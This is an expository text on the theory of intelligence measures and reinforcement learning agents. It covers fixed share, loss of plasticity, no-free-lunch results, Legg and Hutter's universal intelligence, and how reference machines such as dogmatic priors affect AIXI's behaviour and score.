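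Bousquet and Warmuth modify fixed share so that it can also recall earlier experts. They divide the fraction α of each expert's weight according to the experts' weights at earlier steps, with recent steps counting more, instead of dividing it equally. An expert that did well long ago then keeps more weight than one that never did. In their main experiment, 20,000 experts made artificial predictions and only three were ever the best. Picking one expert out of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, while picking one of those three takes fewer than two. Their method recovered faster than plain fixed share whenever an earlier expert became the best again. Bousquet and Warmuth gave both methods the best value of α, which an agent in a new environment would have to learn.

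Another of their experiments alternated one expert in segments of 200 steps with a second in segments of 50. Plain fixed share did worse than no sharing, because 50 steps were too few to raise the second expert's weight. With recall, the weight rose a little further with each short segment, and after about five the agent could use the second expert.

### What it costs to describe the changes

These guarantees are closely related to the number of bits needed to write down when the rules change. A change can come at any of T − 1 places, so stating one takes about log T bits, or 10 bits for T = 1,000. Ten changes in 1,000 steps take about 78 bits. When changes are rare, using the right rule in each segment may save an agent more bits than the schedule of changes takes. If a change has probability ½ at every toss, the schedule takes about one bit per toss. Predicting heads with probability ½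 every time also has a loss of one bit per toss, so knowing the coins' biases no longer guarantees any gain.

A schedule of frequent changes can have a short description if it follows a pattern. "Swap the coins every 20 tosses" takes no more bits to describe for a million tosses than for a thousand. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn to anticipate these swaps, because its error bound depends on the length of the whole description. Fixed share and partition tree weighting would keep incurring extra error at each swap, since neither looks for patterns in the timing of changes. If an infinite schedule follows no law, no finite program can list its changes, so the bound on Solomonoff's total error is infinite.

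Such a schedule can still be manageable if it is random. Suppose the coins swap with probability 1% before each toss. Listing the times of the swaps takes more and more bits, about 800 after 10,000 tosses, but the random process that generates them has a short description. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that fixed share is equivalent to predicting with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved rule changes at random at a fixed rate. With two experts and the right rate, fixed share gives the best possible prediction for this process. The agent still can't know when the next swap will come, and it needs a few surprising tosses to notice the change. If it estimates the rate of swaps from the past, it also assumes that this rate will continue, so Hume's problem applies to the schedule of changes as well as to the coin.

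### Neural networks that stop adapting

Partition tree weighting can always fall back on a fresh base model, whereas training most neural networks on new data adjusts the weights left by the old data. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described how networks can gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on a long series of tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. According to *AltNet* (2025), a network has lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network's. This differs from forgetting, because a network may remember its old tasks well and still learn new ones slowly.

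*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a network can lose plasticity. The network may fail to fit its new training data, or it may fit that data but do badly on similar data it has not seen.

The cause is still unclear. *FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs from earlier research:

- Some neurons become dormant, which means that they hardly respond to any input.
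- The network's internal features become too much alike, so it can distinguish fewer inputs.
- The weights grow very large.
- The signals entering the neurons drift away from their original range.

These signs may be symptoms rather than causes. *AltNet* concludes that the precise cause remains unknown, which also makes plasticity hard to measure directly. Researchers usually judge it by performance.

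Many remedies restore some of the network's initial condition. Continual Backprop and ReDo reset neurons that contribute little or have stopped responding. Other methods move all the weights part of the way back towards a random start, or add a training penalty for large departures from their initial values. A full reset restores the ability to learn but erases what the network had learned. Reset Deep Ensembles reduce this problem by training several networks and resetting one at a time, so the others can keep acting while it relearns. This requires more computation. Like Forget-Me-Not, the method combines a fresh learner with experienced ones.

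Some of the reported damage may also come from how researchers run the tests. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* points out that existing studies assume abrupt changes between tasks, and finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the tasks change gradually. Blending successive tasks during training can help even if the real change is sudden. Blending requires data from both tasks, so it is easier for a designer with stored data than for an agent that meets a new rule without warning.

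### Lifetime and recent scores

When rules change, an agent's average reward over its lifetime can give a different ranking from its recent performance. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time for 900 tosses and 40% of the time for the next 100. Two agents guess each toss and get a reward of 1 for every correct guess. One guesses the side that has come up more often in the entire record, and the other uses only the last nine tosses. On average, they guess correctly about this often:

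| Agent | First 900 tosses | Last 100 tosses | All 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the full record | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Uses the last nine tosses | 55% | 54% | 55% |

The agent with the full record has the better lifetime average, but the agent with the short memory does better after the change. If the coin keeps landing heads 40% of the time, the short-memory agent also takes the lead a little over 300 tosses after the change, so the ranking by lifetime reward depends on when the test stops. The full-record agent keeps guessing heads, now the less likely result, until about 900 tosses after the change, because its record still contains more heads than tails.

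Bousquet and Warmuth found a similar reversal in an experiment that cycled through ten experts three times. In the first cycle, every expert was new and there was nothing useful to recall. Plain fixed share had a slightly lower loss in that cycle and would have looked better if the experiment had ended there. The version with recall did clearly better once the experts started to return.

A lifetime average can also hide a loss of plasticity. Over ten equally long tasks, a network that earns 0.9 per step on the first eight and 0.5 on the last two averages 0.82. A network that earns 0.8 throughout has a lower average, but it is the better choice for an eleventh task if both trends continue.

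Scoring only recent performance increases random error, as predicting from a short window does. A success rate over 100 tosses has a typical random error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points over 1,000. A recent score also leaves out what an agent lost while learning, which matters most when early mistakes cannot be undone.

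## Scoring agents over all environments with equal weights and with simplicity weights

Even in a single environment, the ranking of two agents can depend on which steps a test counts. A score for general intelligence also has to combine results from many environments. The obvious method is to weight them all equally, which seems to favour none of them. If the environments include every possible rule, this gives all agents the same average, even those that ignore everything they see.

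### Equal weights over every possible rule

Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of three bits. After each prediction, it sees the correct bit and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction was right. The test gives equal weight to all eight possible sequences. The table compares three agents. One always predicts 0, one predicts that the previous bit will repeat, and one predicts that it will change. All three start by predicting 0.

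| Sequence | Always 0 | Repeat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Whatever bits an agent has seen, half of the remaining sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1. After 0, 0, for example, only 000 and 001 remain. Every prediction is therefore right half the time, so every method averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three.

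The same argument works when the agent's actions affect what happens. We can describe any environment without chance as a table with one entry for each combination of history and action, where the entry gives the next observation and reward. If an agent has two actions and receives only a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, the table for three steps has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 entries, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible tables.

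In one run the agent uses only three of the 42 entries, and never the same one twice, because its history gets longer at every step. Giving all the tables equal weight is the same as filling in each entry by a separate toss of a fair coin, so the agent can't learn anything about the next entry from the ones it has already used. Its expected reward is ½ at every step and 1.5 in total, whatever it does. With a different set of possible rewards, the expected reward per step is the average of that set.

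This is a form of the no-free-lunch result. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a well-known version in 1997 for algorithms that search for the best option and never try the same option twice.

Equal weights alone do not produce the tie. Suppose the parcel robot faces the same two doors three times, and each door always pays 1 or always pays 0, which gives four possible environments. A robot that always takes the left door averages 1.5. Another robot starts with the left door and switches whenever a door pays nothing. It earns 3 in the two environments where the left door pays, 2 where only the right door pays, and 0 where neither does, for an average of 2. Learning helps this robot because it meets the same doors again.

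### Environments that never return to a state

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed where recurrence matters. He modelled each environment as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, observation and reward. The agent does not see the internal states directly.

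An agent's score is its average reward over all machines whose number of states lies between two limits. Machines of the same size get equal weight. The lower limit prevents a few tiny machines from determining the score. The upper limit keeps the number of machines finite, so the designer can give larger machines as much weight as smaller ones, or more.

The two doors form a machine with one state, and the robot that learns does better there. Hibbard gets a no-free-lunch result only by adding the No Repeating State Condition. Under this condition, a machine can never enter the same state twice, and it must have enough states to last until the test ends. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

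Suppose the robot instead walks through three rooms in order and never goes back. Each room has two doors, and each of the six doors gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 64 arrangements. Every robot's total reward averages 1.5 over these arrangements. The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. Each machine enters that state at most once, so the agent behaves identically in both until it gets there.

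Hibbard argues that the physical universe also meets the condition. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state, provided that some irreversible process is always happening somewhere. Yet people successfully predict much of what happens in it, because the same laws apply in different states. Most of the machines in his average instead have a separate, unrelated rule for every state. Only four of the 64 arrangements of three rooms have the same doors giving a reward in every room, and with 20 rooms it is four out of about a trillion.

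He concludes that a useful score must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Equal weights don't allow this when situations never repeat, because the few lawful environments barely affect the average.

### Environments written as ordinary programs

Hibbard proposed a less abstract measure in which the environments are programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. The programs cannot use recursion or request more memory while running, so each is a finite-state machine. The measure sets a minimum and maximum program length, and the language may include a source of random numbers.

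Short programs of this kind usually respond similarly to similar numbers. For example, the robot might choose a speed between 0 and 1, and a program might give it a reward of 1 minus the distance between that speed and 0.6. A robot that has received 0.90 at speed 0.50 and 0.92 at speed 0.52 can expect about 0.91 at speed 0.51, which it has never tried. If a separate coin toss had set the reward for each speed, the first two results would not help the robot predict the reward at 0.51.

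The choice of language therefore includes an assumption about which situations resemble each other. Hibbard makes this assumption deliberately, because numerical variables describe much of the physical world and people predict that world best with numerical programs. He does not choose a particular language or set the length limits, so his proposal is an outline rather than a usable test.

### Universal intelligence

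Legg and Hutter had already proposed a score that breaks the tie by giving simple environments more weight. They call it universal intelligence. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ in their class. V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's simplicity weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

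The class contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter prefer this limit to discounting, which restricts how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task requires planning further ahead.

Some critics called the limit on rewards unrealistic because the universe has no such limit. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards do not come from the universe. A more accurate model would contain a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and this system could apply the limit. They include the goal system in the environment to keep the definition short.

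Their argument for simplicity weights starts from the fact that many hypotheses about an agent's environment usually fit everything it has observed. The agent therefore needs something other than the data to decide which are most likely, and the most common choice is Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests for people already reward choosing the simplest pattern. In Raven's progressive matrices, a person sees a short series of shapes and picks the shape that comes next, and the correct answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern. Simplicity weights make a test for machines reward the same choice on average. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program because a bit has two possible values.

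In the room example, simplicity weights break the tie. Most of the trillion or so arrangements of 20 rooms follow no pattern, so describing one takes about 40 bits and its weight is about one in a trillion. The rule "the left door always pays" might take 10 bits, which gives it a weight of about one in a thousand. All agents do about equally well across the patternless arrangements, so the ranking depends mainly on the arrangements that have a pattern.

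The argument moves from what an agent should believe to how much a tester should count each environment. This step is reasonable if intelligence means choosing well with limited information. But it depends on Occam's razor being the right response to ignorance, and the score cannot provide evidence for that. An agent that expected complicated worlds would score badly because the score already gives those worlds less weight.

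### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does perfectly in the simplest one and fails in the most complex. Agent B gets half the possible reward in the simplest and does perfectly in the other two.

| Complexity K | Weight | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

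A scores 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0 = 0.3125. B scores 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.03125 = 0.28125. A therefore has the higher universal intelligence, although its plain average is 0.5 and B's is 0.83. B already has the maximum value in the two harder environments, so it could overtake A only by raising its value in the simplest environment from 0.5 to more than 0.625.

We can also combine the three environments into one. Before the agent starts, a lottery picks the first environment with probability 8/13, the second with probability 4/13 and the third with probability 1/13, in proportion to their weights. The agent does not learn which one it got. A's expected reward is 10/13 and B's is 9/13. Multiplying each by 13/32, the sum of the three weights, gives their scores again.

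Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under weak technical conditions, any score that averages performance across environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in a single environment that depends on the score. An agent needs broad ability in that environment because it does not know in advance which rules will apply, and how broad depends on how likely each set of rules is.

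### How different agents compare

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so Legg and Hutter compare some agents by reasoning about how they would score. IBM's Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but scores very low, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and the computer fails in almost every other environment. An agent that chooses at random also scores low, because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

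A basic learning agent does better than both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time, it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It predicts by counting, which works wherever the latest observation is enough to identify the situation.

The basic agent fails in an environment that rewards it for choosing a different action from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but the agent's table doesn't include previous actions. An agent whose table covers the last two steps can learn to alternate. Legg and Hutter infer that the two-step agent scores higher in general, since it can adapt to any pattern the basic agent can.

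This inference leaves out the time it takes to learn a larger table. As in Hutter's coin-flip example, a longer memory may not help until the agent has enough data. A delay can lose most of the reward in the environment that rewards alternation, where the available reward halves at every step. An agent that takes ten steps to learn has already missed more than 99.9% of the total.

Neither table helps an agent plan. In another of their environments, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward or climb for none, and after climbing it slides down and gets 16 times the reward it would have got for resting at that step. Climbing at every opportunity earns more than five times as much in total as resting. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will rest, except when it climbs at random, while one that considers the next two rewards together will climb.

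The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It uses the simplicity weights as its initial probabilities, updates them after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI scores highest because it plans with the same probabilities that the score uses to weight environments, but other agents can do better in individual environments. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

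### Whether easy environments should count most

In Solomonoff's method, programs are possible answers, and preferring short ones makes sense if simpler answers are more likely to be right. Hibbard points out that in a test the programs are questions. Longer programs are usually harder questions, so arguably they should count for more, but simplicity weights make them count for less.

If there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, any set of weights puts at least, say, 99% of the total on some finite list of environments. Two agents that perform equally well on that list can differ in score by at most 1% of the total, however differently they perform elsewhere. A designer can choose which environments are on the list by choosing the weights.

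The score also counts rewards from the first step, when no agent has had time to learn. A few lucky guesses in a simple environment can therefore outweigh skill in a difficult one. Hibbard adds that if early steps always count most, even the best agents will earn almost nothing in very complex environments, because learning takes too long there. Legg and Hutter's definition partly avoids this problem because the timing of rewards depends on the environment, and some environments give none until late.

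Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposes replacing the weighted sum with a series of levels. The agent and the environment play a guessing game. In each round, both produce a bit at the same time, and the agent wins if the bits match. The agent passes the environment if it wins every round after some point. Level m contains all environments with at most m internal states, and the agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes every environment.

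Only four environments have one state. The first always produces 0, the second always produces 1, the third repeats the agent's previous guess, and the fourth produces the opposite of that guess. An agent that repeats the environment's last bit passes the first three. It wins only every other round against the fourth, so it does not pass level 1 and its intelligence is 0.

An agent can pass any level by listing all the environments in it and predicting with the first one that still fits the evidence. At level 1 it makes at most three mistakes. But the list grows quickly, with up to 256 different rules for two states and about 10²⁶ for ten. The agent must also have a limit, because an environment with enough states can simulate the agent and do the opposite of what it predicts.

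This measure gives agents time to learn and has no weights. It ranks two agents at the same level by how soon they pass. Agents can learn because the environments have few states, so the states must recur. But failing a single environment at level 1 sets an agent's score to zero, however many harder ones it passes. If passing required a perfect value, agent B from the worked example would still rank below agent A. Hibbard suggests that an agent could pass by winning only a certain proportion of rounds, above half.

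The game also tests only prediction. A designer who wanted to include tasks such as delivering parcels would have to decide how much success counts as passing and which environments belong to each level. These decisions would affect the ranking much as weights do.

### Whether the world favours simple environments

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure decision-making in many environments but reject Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. They find "simplicity" vague and expect both people and machines to interpret it differently. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, as when particles form galaxies or individuals form firms.

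They also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could report what each plausible one predicts. This objection does not apply to Υ, which gives every environment in its class a positive weight. Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplicity" precise, though only relative to a chosen reference machine. Short laws can produce an intricate galaxy, and K measures the length of the rule rather than the intricacy of its results. A program for one agent's surroundings might still be long, because it may have to specify the agent's location in the universe as well as the laws.

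Their main objection, that nothing shows simple environments are more likely, is harder to answer. Their own research on missing data shows why it matters. Dominitz and Manski report that recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%. Suppose 2% of voters respond to a poll and 52% of them support one candidate. Without assumptions about the other 98%, the candidate's support could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Contacting a thousand times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

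Pollsters often assume that people who don't respond resemble those who do, after adjusting for known differences such as age. This may be the simplest hypothesis, but the responses contain no evidence for it. The unused entries in the table of histories and actions are similar, because only an assumption connects them to what the agent has seen.

Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin with comparisons that do not need probabilities. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Similarly, a third agent with values of 1, 1 and 1 would dominate both A and B, and would score higher than both under any positive weights. A is better in the simplest environment and B is better in the other two, so neither dominates the other, and Υ ranks them only because of its weights.

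People might not score especially well either. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. People should find the pattern in very simple environments, but nobody knows how they would do in more complex ones unlike anything in their experience. Legg and Hutter even ask whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

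In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. One could restrict the test to tasks that people care about now or may care about later, but they note that any restriction brings in strong assumptions. A less restrictive option is to keep every environment and change the reference machine, which changes each environment's weight. Hibbard's proposal does this with a numerical programming language and also limits the length of the programs.

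### A definition that nobody can compute

Υ is not computable because K is not. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so no one could finish testing an agent even if all the weights were known. Legg and Hutter answer that they intended Υ as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence with the definition of a random sequence. Roughly, an infinite sequence is random if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so statisticians run many tests and accept the sequence if it passes. If randomness meant passing those particular tests, someone could build a sequence that follows a rule and still passes them all. In the same way, a machine could contain special routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies and get a respectable IQ score, yet be almost useless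 at anything else. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer a broad definition that can only be tested imperfectly to one that a designer can satisfy by preparing for the test.

The reply explains why an incomputable definition can be useful, but not how to tell whether a practical test comes close to it. Υ is still useful in theory, for example for comparing simple agents. Scoring real systems with it requires replacing K with a computable measure and using only a sample of environments.

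Another critic, Bruce Edmonds, argued that the no-free-lunch result makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the result assumes equal weights, while their measure uses unequal ones. They acknowledged that a more general theorem might limit how high computable agents can score, but they knew of none.

### Defining intelligence by prediction

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and machines, and rejects those based on reward or on success in many environments. Success in many environments seems too broad a criterion, because some viruses infect several species and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call them intelligent. It also can't distinguish foresight from instinct, as in bird migration. And because nobody can list all environments and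 tasks, any test will be biased towards those it includes.

Chen instead proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This would explain why planning seems intelligent, and it gives some credit for understanding where a score based only on results would miss it.

Some criticisms apply less to Υ than to other definitions. Chen argues that rewarding agents at each stage favours greedy ones, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. Υ counts total reward, so in the slide environment it favours the agent that gives up a small reward and climbs. Chen replies that a test of only the final result can't distinguish foresight from luck. This is true of any single environment, but across many environments, a player who happens to refuse the money just before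 the questioner shoots will lose money in the simpler games without a gun.

The two approaches differ on instinct. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by what it does, and say they would not care if it worked by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. Readers who think intelligence requires a particular kind of mental process will find this unsatisfactory.

A definition of intelligence based on prediction still requires weights. Anyone designing a test of accuracy has to choose what the agents must predict. If all three-bit sequences count equally, every predictor averages 1.5 correct answers out of three. The benefits of predictions also depend on the environment, so testing the ability to benefit from them requires choosing environments too.

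### Universal intelligence in current research

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, used the score to describe how AI might develop beyond human-level ability. They described intelligence as a continuum, with artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median human, artificial superintelligence far above it, and AIXI as the upper limit.

They call this use of the score "not literal". They do not calculate Υ for any system or say what value would count as superintelligent. They take from the score the idea of a single scale with an upper limit, and describe the levels informally by comparison with human experts. A superintelligence, for example, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

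Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, whereas a trained model has already learned from a vast amount of text. A fair comparison would either give AIXI the same training data or judge the model's architecture and training algorithm by total reward over a lifetime of learning. A large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. They expect AIXI to overtake it only as the range of tasks widens towards all computable ones and both have learned from the same data.

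## How the reference machine and irreversible mistakes affect the score

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score only relative to a given reference machine, because the machine determines both the weights in the score and the probabilities AIXI uses to plan. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs reference machines on which AIXI behaves very badly, and others on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

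### How AIXI plans

Before each action, AIXI evaluates every possible future in every environment that still fits its history, with the environments initially weighted by simplicity. Leike and Hutter call this weighted combination of environments a mixture. They discount later rewards and scale the total so that an agent earning 0.3 at every step has a value of 0.3.

Changing the reference machine changes the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

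### Two doors and no way back

Suppose the parcel robot has to choose between two doors on its first step and can never go back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door leads to 0. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. The robot has no evidence when it chooses, so it behaves the same way in both. If it goes left, its value is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its value is ½ in each. Every agent's two values add up to 1, so no agent can do well in both environments.

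The robot would do much better if it could choose again at every step. It could try the left door and switch if that gave no reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, its value would be 1 if the left door was the right one and 0.95 if it had to switch. When the first choice is final, the robot still finds out which environment it is in but can no longer use that information.

The ranking of agents on these two environments therefore depends only on the weights. With equal weights, all agents tie. If the first environment's description on the reference machine is 10 bits shorter than the second's, the first counts 1,024 times as much and the robot should go left. Leike and Hutter consider a machine that gives a single environment of this kind 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001,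 regardless of what either could do in other environments.

Comparing agents by dominance, as Dominitz and Manski prefer, avoids weights, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, some computable environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the first agent's action is taken, and 0 forever otherwise. Another environment rewards the second agent's action in the same way.

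### A machine on which no action matters

Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior (a prior is a set of initial probabilities), applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. When the agent has two possible actions, every program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine passes on the other action instead. All 2ᵐ patterns of extra bits have the same length and therefore the same weight.

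Suppose the rest of the program is "the left door always pays" and the robot lives for three steps. At each step, a separate extra bit decides which door pays. If the left door pays on the first step, the robot knows the first bit was 0 but learns nothing about the second. Each choice therefore pays with probability ½, as in the no-free-lunch tables. Other programs may give different rewards, but the swaps always make the two actions equally good on average. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties, and every agent gets the same score.

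This machine is clearly artificial, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and its designer must know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, the proof fails.

### A machine that keeps AIXI to one policy

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, also works for agents that live forever. It starts from any rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out (a computable policy), even a poor one such as staying in the charging bay. Leike and Hutter then add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new reference machine gives this environment 1/ε times as much weight as the original mixture, where ε is small.

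Suppose that ε is 0.01, so the odds in favour of the threat are 100 to 1. The robot expects to earn 0.05 per step in the charging bay, while in reality it could earn 1 per step by delivering parcels. It reasons as follows:

1. If the robot leaves, it expects to earn nothing with probability 100/101. The original mixture has the remaining 1/101 and can promise at most 1 per step, so leaving is worth less than 0.01.
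2. Staying is worth 0.05 whether or not the threat is real, so the robot stays.
3. The threat and the original mixture give the same probability to whatever the robot observes in the bay. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and the odds remain 100 to 1.
4. The robot therefore faces the same comparison at the next step.

After a million steps, the robot may predict events in the charging bay very accurately, but it has no evidence about what happens if it leaves, and only leaving could refute the threat. AIXI will consider leaving only if it expects to earn no more than ε by staying, because it then has little to lose. Staying is the best choice given its initial probabilities, so its calculation contains no error.

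The threat also works in simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI averages 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward does learn this task, because when it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, guessing differently can't lower that reward.

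*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that it doesn't help to rule out the threat for imitating a mixture of all environments instead of a single one. For each environment, one can give much more weight to a copy that differs only by giving no reward after the agent departs from the policy.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

A predictor can start with equally bad odds and soon correct them. Suppose it gives odds of 100 to 1 that a coin lands heads 90% of the time rather than 10%, but 10% is correct. Each tail shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards the truth, so three tails in a row are enough to reverse them. The predictor sees the tails whatever it predicts, but the robot would have to leave the bay to get the evidence it needs.

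The two reference machines can differ only slightly. With ε = 0.01, a 7-bit prefix is enough to run the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one. Those 7 extra bits of complexity raise the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by about 2.4, but the same change of machine can make AIXI lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

### How far the score can move

AIXI can score close to the minimum if it plans with one reference machine and the tester uses another. An agent that plans like AIXI but minimizes its reward gets the lowest possible score. No program can carry out this agent's policy exactly, but one can store its actions for a limited number of steps in a table. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 steps carry 99.4% of the weight, so following a table for those steps gives a score within 0.006 of the minimum. AIXI follows the table if it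 plans with a dogmatic machine whose ε is small enough.

The tester can produce a similar result without changing AIXI by choosing a scoring machine that gives 99% of the weight to one environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

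A simple policy can also score close to the maximum. If the tester uses the dogmatic machine for "do nothing", the agent with the highest score does nothing until the remaining rewards count for little, so an agent that never does anything scores almost as high.

Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence for this reason, but accept that it may still serve as a gold standard. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. The results show that some machines produce absurd rankings, but not that an ordinary programming language would.

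### Doing as well as possible in the end

Another way to judge agents is by how well they eventually act in each environment, which requires no weights. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent's value at each step with the best value still attainable given its history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall tends to zero in every environment of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over time tends to zero, which allows bad mistakes to continue as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero.

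Under both definitions, an agent can still count as optimal after an irreversible mistake. A robot that has gone through the wrong door counts as optimal because no policy could earn more from that point on. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), which introduces a software demonstration of such agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good standard in general environments.

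AIXI does not meet even the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with fixed initial probabilities can meet it in all computable environments. AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them, and a better reference machine can't solve this problem.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard, at least if its discount function is computable. Suppose the left door always pays ½ and the right door pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, trying the right door six times in a row lowers the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.37. An agent whose shortfall tends to zero must therefore eventually stop making such runs. But another environment could be identical until then and afterwards pay 1 for the right door from the sixth consecutive try, for as long as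 the agent keeps choosing it. A run there would be worth about 0.77, but the agent never discovers this because it no longer tries the right door six times in a row.

An agent can meet the weak standard when the discount factor is constant. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all deterministic environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step n it also has a 1 in n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. The bursts become rarer but longer, so the agent eventually tests every plan that matters within its horizon. This agent is not computable. For any computable deterministic agent, someone can write an environment that runs the agent's program and rewards only the actions the agent does not take, much as in Putnam's argument about predictors.

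Some far-sighted agents cannot meet even the weak standard. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step 1,000 gives half of its remaining weight to rewards from step 2,000 onwards. A reward that takes 1,000 steps to unlock is then worth looking for, as is one that takes 2,000 steps when the agent reaches step 2,000. Searching for such rewards indefinitely would take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

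### Adding exploration or optimism

An agent can escape the dogmatic prior by sometimes acting on a possibility it considers unlikely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple way to do this. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, then follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of its discount weight before drawing again. In the charging bay, about one draw in a hundred gives an environment other than the threat. Eventually the robot draws one in which leaving is best, and it leaves. If it continues to earn rewards, it can discard the threat.

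Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. But the method does not meet the strong standard. In their counterexample, a better route might open at any time, so the agent keeps checking for it. The checks become rarer but never stop, and the agent loses a fixed amount of value each time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still names Thompson sampling as a remedy for the dogmatic prior.

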